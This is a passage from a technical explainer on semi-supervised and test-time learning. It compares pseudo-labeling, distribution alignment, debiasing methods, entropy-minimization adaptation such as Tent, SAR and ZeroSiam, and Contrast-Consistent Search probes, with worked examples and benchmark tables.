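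Mixup's practical limits are more serious. When Arazo and colleagues trained on 250 labeled images of house numbers and no unlabeled ones, mixup raised the error from 43.60 ± 3.35 to 53.15 ± 6.54 percent. With 500 labels or more, it lowered the error. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns that very long training with mixup may also reduce accuracy on new examples.

Mixup does not prevent collapse either. A blend of two images that both have the pseudo-label "cat" also has the label "cat" with probability 1, so once a model labels almost every image "cat", blending softens few of the targets.

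### Guaranteed labels

Naive pseudo-labeling adds up the loss over all images, labeled and unlabeled. Arazo and colleagues rewrite this sum as

total loss = N_l · L_l + N_u · L_u

where N_l and N_u are the numbers of labeled and unlabeled images, and L_l and L_u are the average losses on each. With 500 labeled and 44,500 unlabeled images, the unlabeled average counts 89 times as much. A change to the network that lowers the average loss on pseudo-labels by 0.01 is then worthwhile even if it raises the average loss on true labels by 0.88. Training can therefore reduce the total by fitting wrong pseudo-labels at the expense of the labeled images.

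Oversampling corrects this by repeating the labeled images. If every batch of 100 contains 16 labeled images, the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images falls from 89 to 84/16 = 5.25. Each labeled image then appears about 17 times for every pass through the unlabeled ones.

Multiplying the labeled loss by 17 would have the same effect on average. But with random batches of 100, about one batch in three would contain no labeled image, and a larger weight would have no effect on those batches. Arazo and colleagues chose oversampling because it gives frequent corrections instead of occasional large ones. FixMatch gets a similar result by putting 64 labeled images in every batch and averaging the two losses separately.

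This remedy depends on the labels being correct and on the labeled images resembling the ones the network gets wrong. It also weakens as the network memorizes the labeled images, because images it already classifies correctly with near certainty have little further effect on training. With 64 labeled images per batch, each of the 500 would appear about 158 times per pass through the unlabeled data, which probably explains why the error rose again at that setting.

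Schmutz and colleagues use the labeled images in another way. They subtract from the unlabeled loss the same loss computed on the labeled inputs:

loss = cross-entropy on labels + λ · (unlabeled loss − same loss on labeled inputs)

With the entropy term, this rewards confidence on unlabeled images and penalizes it on labeled ones. If labels are missing at random, the two parts in brackets are equal on average, so the expected loss is the same as in supervised training. The resulting guarantees do not need the cluster assumption. Schmutz and colleagues also found that their versions of pseudo-labeling and FixMatch were better calibrated. With only a few dozen labels, however, the subtracted average is a noisy estimate, so the two parts may not cancel well in any single run.

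### Distribution alignment

Distribution alignment rescales predictions so that, on average, each class appears as often as expected. Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, added it to MixMatch. They keep a running average r(c) of the model's probability for each class over the last 128 batches of unlabeled images. They estimate the expected share p(c) from the labeled examples. For a prediction q, the aligned label is

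aligned q(c) = q(c) · p(c)/r(c), divided by the sum over all classes

Suppose the prediction is (0.6, 0.4), the running average is (0.75, 0.25) and the expected shares are (0.5, 0.5):

1. Multiply by the ratios: 0.6 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.8.
2. Divide by the sum, 1.2, to get (0.33, 0.67).

The pseudo-label has changed from the first class to the second. Sharpening at T = 0.5 then makes it (0.2, 0.8).

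In this example, alignment in effect raises the cutoff for choosing the first class from 0.5 to 0.75, so predictions between those values change class. A method for training strong language models on labels from weaker ones adjusts its cutoff for the same purpose. Confident predictions keep their class, since a probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.86.

Alignment therefore counteracts the feedback loop. As the model predicts "cat" more often, the running average for "cat" rises, and each new image needs a higher predicted probability of "cat" to get that label.

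#### Confident single answers, varied answers overall

The idea goes back to work by Bridle, Heading and MacKay in 1991. They proposed to maximize the mutual information between a classifier's inputs and outputs, which measures how much the output depends on the input. Berthelot and colleagues show that it equals

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

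Maximizing the second part, with its minus sign, is entropy minimization. The first part rewards variety across the dataset. For yes/no questions:

| Model's answers | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 to everything | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Certain "yes" to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain, half "yes" and half "no" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Both worthless solutions to the consistency loss now get the lowest possible score. But the last model gets the highest score even if all its answers are wrong or it has sorted the images by background color. In 2010, Krause, Perona and Gomes used the same objective to find clusters without labels and added a penalty on complex classifiers, which limits such arbitrary divisions.

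The first part is largest when all classes are equally common, but they may not be in the data. Berthelot and colleagues therefore rescale predictions toward the class proportions in the labeled data. This also avoids adding a loss term with its own weight.

#### How much alignment helps

Berthelot and colleagues removed parts of ReMixMatch one at a time, using one set of 250 labels from CIFAR-10:

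| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full ReMixMatch | 5.94% |
| Without distribution alignment | 7.28% |
| Without strong augmentation | 12.51% |
| Without weak augmentation | 29.36% |

Alignment lowered the error by 1.34 points. This is probably a real gain, since the full method's error has a spread of only 0.34 points across different sets of labels, but it is much smaller than the gain from augmentation. The average predictions also stayed closer to the true class proportions throughout training.

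With 40 labels, alignment alone did not prevent collapse. Berthelot and colleagues also needed a loss that trains the model to recognize how far an image has been rotated. The correct rotation is known for every image, so the network can learn from this task without relying on its own predictions.

### When the class proportions are unknown or skewed

Alignment does harm if the expected proportions are wrong. Suppose 90 percent of the unlabeled photographs show dogs and 10 percent show cats, and a well-calibrated model has a running average of (0.9, 0.1). Alignment toward equal shares lowers a dog probability of 0.8 to 0.31. Every photograph with an original dog probability below 0.9 gets the label "cat", although most of those between 0.5 and 0.9 show dogs.

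A small labeled set may not be enough to estimate the right class proportions. Benchmarks often use exactly four labels per class, so the label counts are not evidence of the proportions in the unlabeled data. If someone instead labels 40 images chosen at random, a class that makes up 10 percent of the data will have four labeled images on average, but could easily have two or six.

#### DebiasPL

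Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found that pseudo-labels can be badly skewed even when the data are balanced. With four labeled images per class on CIFAR-10, FixMatch often labeled ships as planes. They also found skew in CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". On ImageNet, it assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute much of the skew to classes that look alike.

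Their method, DebiasPL, subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the running average from the logits before choosing a pseudo-label:

corrected logit for c = logit for c − λ ln r(c)

They set λ to 0.5. With a running average of (0.75, 0.25), this changes the earlier prediction of (0.6, 0.4) to (0.46, 0.54). The label changes again, but by a smaller margin than with alignment.

DebiasPL also changes the loss on the strongly altered copy. It adds λ ln r(c) to the logits there, which puts rarely predicted classes at a disadvantage during training. The network has to learn larger logits for those classes to compensate. The accuracies below are for FixMatch with 40 labels on the balanced dataset, and with labels for 30 percent of a skewed version whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest:

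| Method | CIFAR-10 | Skewed CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 86.1% | 73.5% |
| With corrected pseudo-labels | 93.3% | 79.6% |
| With the changed loss as well | 94.6% | 80.6% |

A test on ImageNet shows both the feedback loop and the correction. CLIP alone classified 59.6 percent of images correctly. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a network with FixMatch, using CLIP's confident predictions in place of human labels, accuracy fell to 55.7 percent. With DebiasPL, accuracy rose to 68.3 percent.

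Wang, Wu and colleagues present DebiasPL as needing no knowledge of the class proportions, and the user does not have to supply any, but the method still pulls predictions toward equal shares. At λ = 1, its correction to the pseudo-labels is identical to distribution alignment with equal shares, and at λ = 0.5 it applies half of that correction to the logits. In the example with 90 percent dogs, a dog probability of 0.8 becomes 0.57 and the image keeps its label, while images with dog probabilities between 0.5 and 0.75 still change to "cat". The benchmarks also favor this pull, since CIFAR-10's test images are evenly divided among the classes even when the training images are skewed.

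#### Skewed data and pretrained models

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, measured the harm of assuming equal class proportions by adapting CLIP to unlabeled datasets in which some classes were far more common than others. Existing methods that make this assumption lost the most accuracy on the common classes, whereas supervised training on skewed data usually hurts the rare classes most.

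The cause is the same as in the dog example. To equalize the classes, these methods give many images of common classes a rare class's label. Training on such a label moves the image's features toward the text for the rare class and away from the text for the true one. The networks also began to rely on the background instead of the object, and CLIP's existing confusions, such as between "beach" and "sea ice", became worse.

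Chen, Hou and colleagues respond by keeping the original CLIP as a fixed reference, which can't drift during training but contains CLIP's own mistakes. If the adapted model raises the probability of a class other than CLIP's first choice, they check whether the image's original features are closer to the average image of that class or to that of CLIP's choice. If the other class is farther away, they return part of the added probability to CLIP's choice before training on the corrected prediction. A second stage then refines the rare and easily confused classes. The full method improved average accuracy on nine datasets by 4.71 points over earlier methods.

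Other methods from 2026 still balance the classes. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) starts from a class-balanced set of pseudo-labels, and *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026) weights each pseudo-label according to its class's frequency. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) caps the number of images per class at the average for the least common predicted classes. A cap wastes data by discarding images, but it does not move any of them into the wrong class.

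Sometimes the labeled set is the skewed one. In medical imaging, for example, a small labeled set may contain very few examples of some conditions. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compensates with pseudo-labels based on text descriptions of the classes.

### Separating the producer of pseudo-labels from the learner

A classifier network has two parts. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and a final part, the head, turns those numbers into class probabilities. In FixMatch, one head both produces the pseudo-labels and learns from them. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, use two heads on the same feature extractor:

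- The main head learns only from true labels and produces the pseudo-labels.
- The pseudo head learns only from pseudo-labels, and users discard it after training.

The loss is

loss = cross-entropy of main head on true labels + λ · cross-entropy of pseudo head on pseudo-labels

Both terms train the feature extractor, so a wrong pseudo-label can still distort the features, but it no longer moves the main head's decision boundary directly. Mean Teacher separates the two roles less completely, because its teacher is an average of students that were trained on the teacher's targets.

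With four labels per class, the main head's boundary may still be badly placed, since many boundaries classify the labeled images correctly but classify the rest differently. Debiased Self-Training adds a third, worst-case head and trains it to classify the labeled images correctly while its other predictions differ from the pseudo-labels as often as possible. It then trains the feature extractor so that even this head's predictions match the pseudo-labels. This moves the features of unlabeled images away from the boundary, so the choice of boundary matters less.

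Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested these parts on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. They started from networks that had already trained on ImageNet, either with or without its labels. The table gives accuracies:

| Method | Pretrained with labels | Pretrained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 labels only | 48.2% | 46.5% |
| FixMatch | 53.1% | 51.4% |
| Two heads that label for each other | 53.4% | 52.5% |
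| Separate pseudo head, one layer | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Separate pseudo head, several layers | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| With the worst-case head as well | 70.4% | 68.2% |

Using two heads made almost no difference when both learned from pseudo-labels. Training the main head without pseudo-labels gained 7 to 10 points over FixMatch, and adding the worst-case head gained about as much again.

Much of the improvement came from the classes where FixMatch was least accurate. FixMatch raised accuracy on some classes from about 60 percent to 80 percent, while accuracy on others fell from 15 percent to zero. Its average accuracy on the 20 worst classes was 1.0 percent. The pseudo head alone raised this to 28.5 percent, and the full method raised it to 34.5 percent.

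The gains were smaller for networks that started from random weights. With four labels per class, Debiased Self-Training raised FixMatch's accuracy from 87.2 to 89.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 50.6 to 56.1 on CIFAR-100. Training took about 7 percent longer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues used a single set of labeled images for each dataset. They also found that the choice of images strongly affects which classes do well, so the gain may vary with that choice.

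The worst-case head relies on the pseudo-labels being mostly right, because mistakes on unlabeled images are defined only by those labels. If the main head labels an entire breed of dog as "cat", training with the worst-case head makes the features fit that mistake more firmly. The two-head design has since spread to other fields. *Dual Classification Head Self-training Network for Cross-scene Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025), for example, uses it to classify images with many color bands.

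### Starting from a large pretrained vision model

Most semi-supervised methods were designed for networks with random starting weights, but large pretrained models already separate many classes well. A linear classifier on the fixed features of DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without labels, reaches 91.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with limited labeled data. When accuracy starts this high, unlabeled images can improve it less and wrong pseudo-labels can lower it further.

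Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested this on six harder datasets, including satellite photographs, eye scans and road scenes. They used two label counts for each, which gave 12 settings. They adapted CLIP and DINOv2 with LoRA and AdaptFormer, two techniques that train a small number of added weights and leave the original ones fixed. Average accuracies in percent were:

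| Model and technique | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | Plain self-training | Combined pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6 | 53.7 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 61.2 |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 61.5 |

On average, FixMatch did worse than training on labels alone in all four rows, while SoftMatch helped with CLIP and hurt with DINOv2. The results varied widely between datasets. With CLIP and LoRA, SoftMatch raised accuracy from 72.1 to 83.7 percent on satellite photographs with two labels per class, but lowered it from 60.1 to 42.9 percent on road scenes with five labels per class.

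Starting SoftMatch from a better model did not solve the problem. On three datasets where training on labels alone had done better, Zhang, Mai and colleagues first trained DINOv2 on the labels and then applied SoftMatch. Accuracy fell from 54.0 to 50.1 percent on road scenes and from 68.4 to 63.5 percent on photographs of textures.

The last column of the table shows their own method. It fine-tunes each of the two pretrained models with each of the two techniques on the labeled images, which gives four classifiers. Each classifier votes on the class of every unlabeled image, so three votes for "cat" and one for "dog" become the soft label (0.75, 0.25). Equal votes prevent the most confident classifier from dominating. A fresh copy of one pretrained model then trains once on these labels, without a confidence threshold. Because the labels never change, the new model's mistakes cannot affect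 them. The comparison is uneven because this method uses two pretrained models and the others use only one. But with a single pretrained model and two techniques, the averages were still 56.7 to 59.7 percent, higher than with labeled images alone in every row.

These results are less favorable to FixMatch than those of Chen, Jiang and colleagues, who tested ImageNet-pretrained networks on 11 datasets. In their tests, FixMatch raised average accuracy from 53.2 to 59.3 percent, DebiasPL reached 66.9 percent, and FixMatch with Debiased Self-Training reached 71.1 percent. Zhang, Mai and colleagues used stronger pretrained models and deliberately chose tasks on which those models do poorly. They did not test DebiasPL or Debiased Self-Training, so we don't know whether those remedies would have prevented the losses.

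They also chose all settings without labels, by ranking each candidate on seven measures, such as how well the model's features form clusters. The chosen settings averaged 2.6 points below the best available accuracy, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. This is encouraging for tasks with no validation labels, although 2.6 points is as large as some of the differences between methods.

In microscopy, too, results depend on the method. *μMatch* (2026) took pretrained models and trained them to outline cell structures in electron microscope images. For cell nuclei, the best semi-supervised method raised the segmentation score from 0.375 to 0.574, where 1 is perfect. For mitochondria, the best method was Mean Teacher, which improved on supervised training by about 7.6 percent. FixMatch worsened results in every case.

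## Entropy minimization with no labels: adapting image models at test time

In semi-supervised learning, a few true labels keep correcting a model while it trains on its own predictions, but test-time adaptation has no labels. An image classifier trained on labeled photographs is put to use on images that look different, perhaps because of fog or a worn camera sensor, and continues training on them as they arrive. It usually has no access to the original training data, which may be private or too large to distribute. Many methods lower the entropy of the model's predictions, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that this can let errors accumulate.

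### Tent

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) were the first to use entropy as the only loss at test time. They had noticed that predictions on corrupted photographs were more often correct when their entropy was low, and that stronger corruption raised both entropy and the true loss.

With a single image, the model could reach zero entropy simply by giving its favored class all the probability. Tent therefore lowers the average entropy of a whole batch and changes only a few parameters that all images share. These belong to the normalization layers, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

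x̄ = (x − μ)/σ

x′ = γ x̄ + β

Tent recomputes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each test batch. Gradient descent on the entropy then adjusts the scale γ and shift β, which make up less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. The model has already classified the batch by then, so the update affects only later batches.

The table gives error rates. Both CIFAR rows average over 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity.

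| Test images | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| Handwritten digits, model trained on house numbers | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On both CIFAR datasets, most of the improvement came from recomputing μ and σ, which does not involve entropy. The entropy loss then lowered the error by another 3 to 5 points. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, it lowered the error from 49.9 to 44.0 percent.

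Some early results were worse. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, a harder change, Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 percent. It did not improve results on ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary photographs. Updating all the model's parameters never worked better than leaving it unchanged, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then reduced accuracy.

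### Passing through the accurate solution

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this rise and fall in a two-dimensional example with two classes, each a normally distributed cloud of points. The model, a normalization layer followed by logistic regression, first learns from clean, labeled points. The researchers then rotate the clouds by 20 degrees and add noise, mostly across the direction that separates the classes. Tent adapts the model for 60,000 steps by changing only the normalization layer's two scales, γ₁ and γ₂.

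If the noise has a variance of 4 in the main direction, the model finds an accurate solution and stays there. If the variance is 25, accuracy also improves at first, but the model then moves past the accurate solutions and ends up confident and inaccurate.

A simpler case shows how lower entropy can lead away from the right answer. Suppose the logit is γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂, and both inputs have an overall variance of 1. The first input averages 0.6 for "yes" and −0.6 for "no". The second averages zero for both classes, but its correlation with the first is −0.6. If the inputs are normally distributed within each class and the overall size of the two scales stays fixed, the results are:

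| γ₂/γ₁ | Typical size of the logit, relative to the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1.00 | 81.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 87.2% |
| 0 | 1.58 | 77.3% |
| −0.5 | 1.92 | 68.8% |
| −1 | 2.00 | 63.9% |

Adding some of the second input cancels noise in the first, and a ratio of 0.6 does this best. Subtracting the second input instead adds noise, which makes the logits larger, so the predictions become more confident and their entropy falls. Training on true labels would stop at 0.6, while the entropy loss favors continuing to −1.

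### Periodic resets

To see how often this happens with real networks, Press, Schneider and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million corrupted ImageNet photographs, ten times as long as the previous standard test. One corruption gradually replaces another, such as fog turning to rain. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted model.

Their own method, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets, it uses the loss from an earlier method called ETA, which ignores high-entropy predictions and predictions that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA is ETA with an added penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. CoTTA uses a teacher model and restores a random 0.1 percent of the weights at every step. The accuracies for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, were:

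| Method | Average over five benchmarks | Long streams of medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| New μ and σ only | 28.9% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 9.2% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 19.1% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 25.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 37.9% | 38.9% |

On the long streams, adding resets to ETA raised accuracy from 1.1 to 38.9 percent. Resets work because the model adapts faster than it declines. On held-out corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps, so a freshly reset model soon recovers. The exact interval between resets matters little. Accuracy was 46.0 percent with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7 percent with 1,000 and 46.4 percent with 2,000. Choosing the interval still required labels for the held-out corruptions.

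EATA's penalty did not protect every network. On the medium streams, a vision transformer, which is a different type of image network, was 42.0 percent accurate without adaptation, 38.5 percent with EATA and 50.2 percent with RDumb. But resets only limit how far a model can drift, and adaptation can do harm within 1,000 steps. On the hardest streams, RDumb lowered one transformer's accuracy from 9.3 to 8.0 percent.

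The weights grew in size throughout adaptation, but the growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, too late to be a useful warning. Testing on small datasets can also miss the problem, since Tent did not collapse on corrupted CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Tent's original rationale was that confident predictions are usually right, so the model should learn most from them. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this on ImageNet photographs with moderate noise. They removed every image that the model initially classified correctly, 45 percent of the total, and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 points with all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by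 7.88 points.

Correct initial predictions are therefore not essential to the early gains. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues propose that entropy minimization works by tightening clusters of similar images. They ran Tent for 50,000 steps on many corrupted datasets and tracked the features that the network passes to its final layer. Two measurements describe what happened:

- **Cluster quality** measures how compact and well separated the groups of test images are. It improved in more than 98 percent of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the rise, larger improvements went with larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.70.
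- **Distance from the training data** compares the centers of these groups with the average features of each class in ordinary, uncorrupted images. It barely changed while accuracy rose, then grew as accuracy fell. During the fall, its correlation with the change in accuracy was −0.79.

The final layer stays fixed during adaptation, so it classifies features correctly only while they remain close to those it was trained on. Tighter clusters help at first because they keep similar images together. Later, the clusters stay tight but drift to places where the final layer assigns them the wrong classes. This account explains how entropy can keep falling while accuracy first rises and then falls, though the evidence is correlational and comes from 16 broad classes that cover about a fifth of the images. Language models that train on their own answers can show a similar pattern.

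### Estimating accuracy without labels

*The Entropy Enigma* also turns the effect into a way to estimate how accurate the original model is on a new dataset. If the model already separates the classes well, adaptation should change few of its predictions. The method runs RDumb for 1,000 steps and records which of 1,000 images change class. Each change counts more if the model was initially confident in its prediction compared with the other images. If W is the weighted total, the estimated accuracy in percent is

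accuracy = 0.00036 W² − 0.32 W + 75.66

A total of 100, for example, gives an estimate of 47 percent. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues fitted this curve to labeled datasets, but applying it to a new dataset requires no further labels.

Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, compared with 8.17 for the best earlier method. The model's average confidence, used as the estimate, was off by 26.02 points. The new method was still off by 21.61 points on photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and by 18.07 on images from classes outside ImageNet. It also worked poorly on CIFAR-10, where adaptation changed almost no predictions. It estimates the original model's accuracy, so it does not directly show whether the adapted model has collapsed.

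### Two trivial solutions

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can lower its entropy without learning anything useful. One is to scale up the logits. If a yes/no model multiplies every logit by ten, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.98 and the entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.086, but no prediction changes class. The other is to predict the same class for every image.

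When Chen, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on photographs with simulated snow, the logits grew rapidly and a single class became increasingly dominant. *The Entropy Enigma* argues that growing logits are usually not the cause of failure at test time, because the final layer does not train. The features entering this layer can still grow, so the two papers are compatible. But growth alone does not change accuracy, so the loss of accuracy must come from features moving across class boundaries.

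### Discarding uncertain images

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied three conditions common in practice: images that arrive one at a time, several corruptions mixed together, and long runs of images from the same class. All three distort the μ and σ that a normalization layer computes from a batch. When images arrived in class order, Tent lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 18.0 to 2.1 percent.

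Some networks avoid this problem by computing μ and σ separately for each image, but even these could collapse to predicting one class for every image. Just before the collapse, the gradients suddenly became very large. They then fell almost to zero, because the entropy gradient vanishes once predictions are certain, so the loss could no longer move the model out of this state.

The method that Niu and colleagues propose, SAR, adds three defenses:

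1. It ignores images whose entropy is above 2.76, which is 40 percent of the maximum for 1,000 classes. This removes many of the images with very large gradients.
2. It looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on the entropy, so that a single bad update does less damage.
3. It restores the original weights when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

With images in class order, the accuracies were:

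| Version | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 with per-image normalization |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| Entropy loss only | 47.6% | 24.6% |
| Ignoring high-entropy images | 53.1% | 31.7% |
| With stable weights as well | 54.5% | 37.0% |
| With resets as well | 58.2% | 37.0% |

The resets helped the transformer mainly on snow and frost, where it had collapsed despite the other defenses. They did not change the ResNet's average accuracy, even though SAR still did worse than no adaptation on some corruptions. In the main comparison, SAR lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 40.4 to 23.9 percent on snow and from 18.7 to 7.1 percent on elastic distortion. A model can evidently lose much of its accuracy without its entropy becoming low enough to trigger a reset.

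Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) point out in *REALM* that ignoring uncertain images leaves few updates at the start and can exclude some classes more than others. They reduce the influence of these images gradually instead of discarding them.

### An asymmetric network

ZeroSiam keeps every image and changes the network instead. It inserts a small extra layer, the predictor, between the features and the final layer. Each image then gets two sets of probabilities: p, which passes through the predictor, and q, which bypasses it. The loss is

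loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

Here H is the entropy and D measures how much p and q differ. Training treats q as a fixed target in the second term, which makes the design asymmetric. The predictor initially leaves the features unchanged, so p and q start out equal. Chen, Niu and colleagues argue that a layer this simple learns shortcuts, such as favoring one class, faster than the rest of the network. The shortcut then makes p differ from q, and the second term penalizes that difference.

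The loss alone does not rule out collapse, because both terms are zero if p and q give every image the same class with certainty. Protection against collapse has to come from how training proceeds. Chen, Niu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training settles at an entropy above zero.

They tested ZeroSiam on five networks with severely corrupted images. The table gives average accuracies for three kinds of stream. In the last, the model adapted only on images it had initially misclassified and was then tested on all images.

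| Method | Images in class order | Mixed corruptions | Only misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 30.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 38.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| EATA | 40.7% | 42.9% | 33.5% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.9% | 44.2% | 52.0% |

Tent lost accuracy in the last column but gained 10.50 points in *The Entropy Enigma*, which also excluded correctly classified images. That experiment used milder noise, while here the corruption was severe and the images arrived one at a time. Whether wrong initial predictions do harm can therefore depend on these conditions.

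ZeroSiam's advantage was smallest on mixed corruptions, where EATA was more accurate on one of the five networks (41.3 percent against 39.3). On noisy images sorted by class, ZeroSiam raised a small transformer's accuracy from 1.8 to 26.5 percent, but almost three quarters of its answers were still wrong.

### Bias that exists before adaptation

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace the single-class solution to a skew that is present before adaptation starts. A change in the images can push the features of one class across the decision boundary and into the cluster of another. Entropy minimization then tightens the merged cluster around the wrong class. They show this with microscope images of breast tissue from different hospitals and with ImageNet photographs:

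| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

In both tissue examples, the model had been trained on data from hospital 2. Adaptation brought its predictions closer to the true proportions when the skew was moderate, but when the skew was strong, the model ended up classifying every tumor as normal tissue.

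Their remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), divides each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of images with the same predicted class. If the model predicts "normal" for 85 percent of images and "tumor" for 15 percent, each "normal" image gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and each "tumor" image gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33, so both predicted classes have the same total weight. Distribution alignment also counteracts a dominant class, but by changing the predictions themselves.

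On the tissue images, DSBR raised a ResNet's accuracy from 87.4 to 96.5 percent, averaged over all pairs of hospitals with both classes weighted equally. Tent averaged 87.9 percent, but on many pairs it fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Nielen and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images after adaptation, because average accuracy over the whole stream can stay high even if the model collapses near the end. Across four medical datasets, DSBR gained 4.2 points with ResNets and 2.6 with transformers.

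These results support the view that early skew drives much of the collapse, but they don't establish how much skew a model can take before it collapses. DSBR needs a good estimate of the predicted proportions, which is hard to get when images arrive in class order. With ImageNet-C images in that order, a transformer using DSBR's default setting reached 42.2 percent accuracy, well below Tent's 53.0 percent. Averaging the proportions over more batches raised DSBR's accuracy to 56.2 percent. On brain scans, where the original models were inaccurate, DSBR raised a ResNet's accuracy only from 42.9 to 44.0 percent and lowered a transformer's from 37.2 to 36.5 percent.

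## Confidence terms in language-model probes and weak-to-strong training

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model much of the information it needs for later tasks. The remaining problem is to draw that information out, sometimes with poor labels or none. Researchers have tried confidence and consistency losses for this too.

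### Contrast-Consistent Search

A language model can output a falsehood because people often write it, even when the numbers inside the network would allow a classifier to identify the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read answers to yes/no questions from those numbers without any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

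1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the language model on both and record its hidden state, a list of numbers from one of its layers.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" list from every "Yes" list and the average "No" list from every "No" list, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns each list into a probability that the statement is true. The language model itself does not change.

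If the probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of p⁺ and the "No" statement p⁻, the loss for the question is the sum of two parts:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Consistency here means that a statement and its negation have probabilities that add up to one. The table shows both losses for four pairs of answers:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
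|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |

The 50/50 answer has no consistency loss, but it has the highest confidence loss of any consistent pair. The confidence loss alone would not penalize a probe that labels both statements false, so the method needs both losses.

A probe that answers "yes" to every question would have zero loss, but step 3 rules it out. After the subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" lists both average zero. The probe's logit is a weighted sum of the list plus a constant, so its average is the same for both groups. A probe that always answered "yes" would give every "Yes" statement a higher logit than its "No" partner, so the two averages would differ.

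The loss cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table, in which the probe gives opposite answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which cannot fall below 50 percent. They tested CCS on ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer. The results below are averages over five language models:

| Method | Accuracy | Spread across question wordings |
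|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| The same, with the cutoff set to give half of each answer | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
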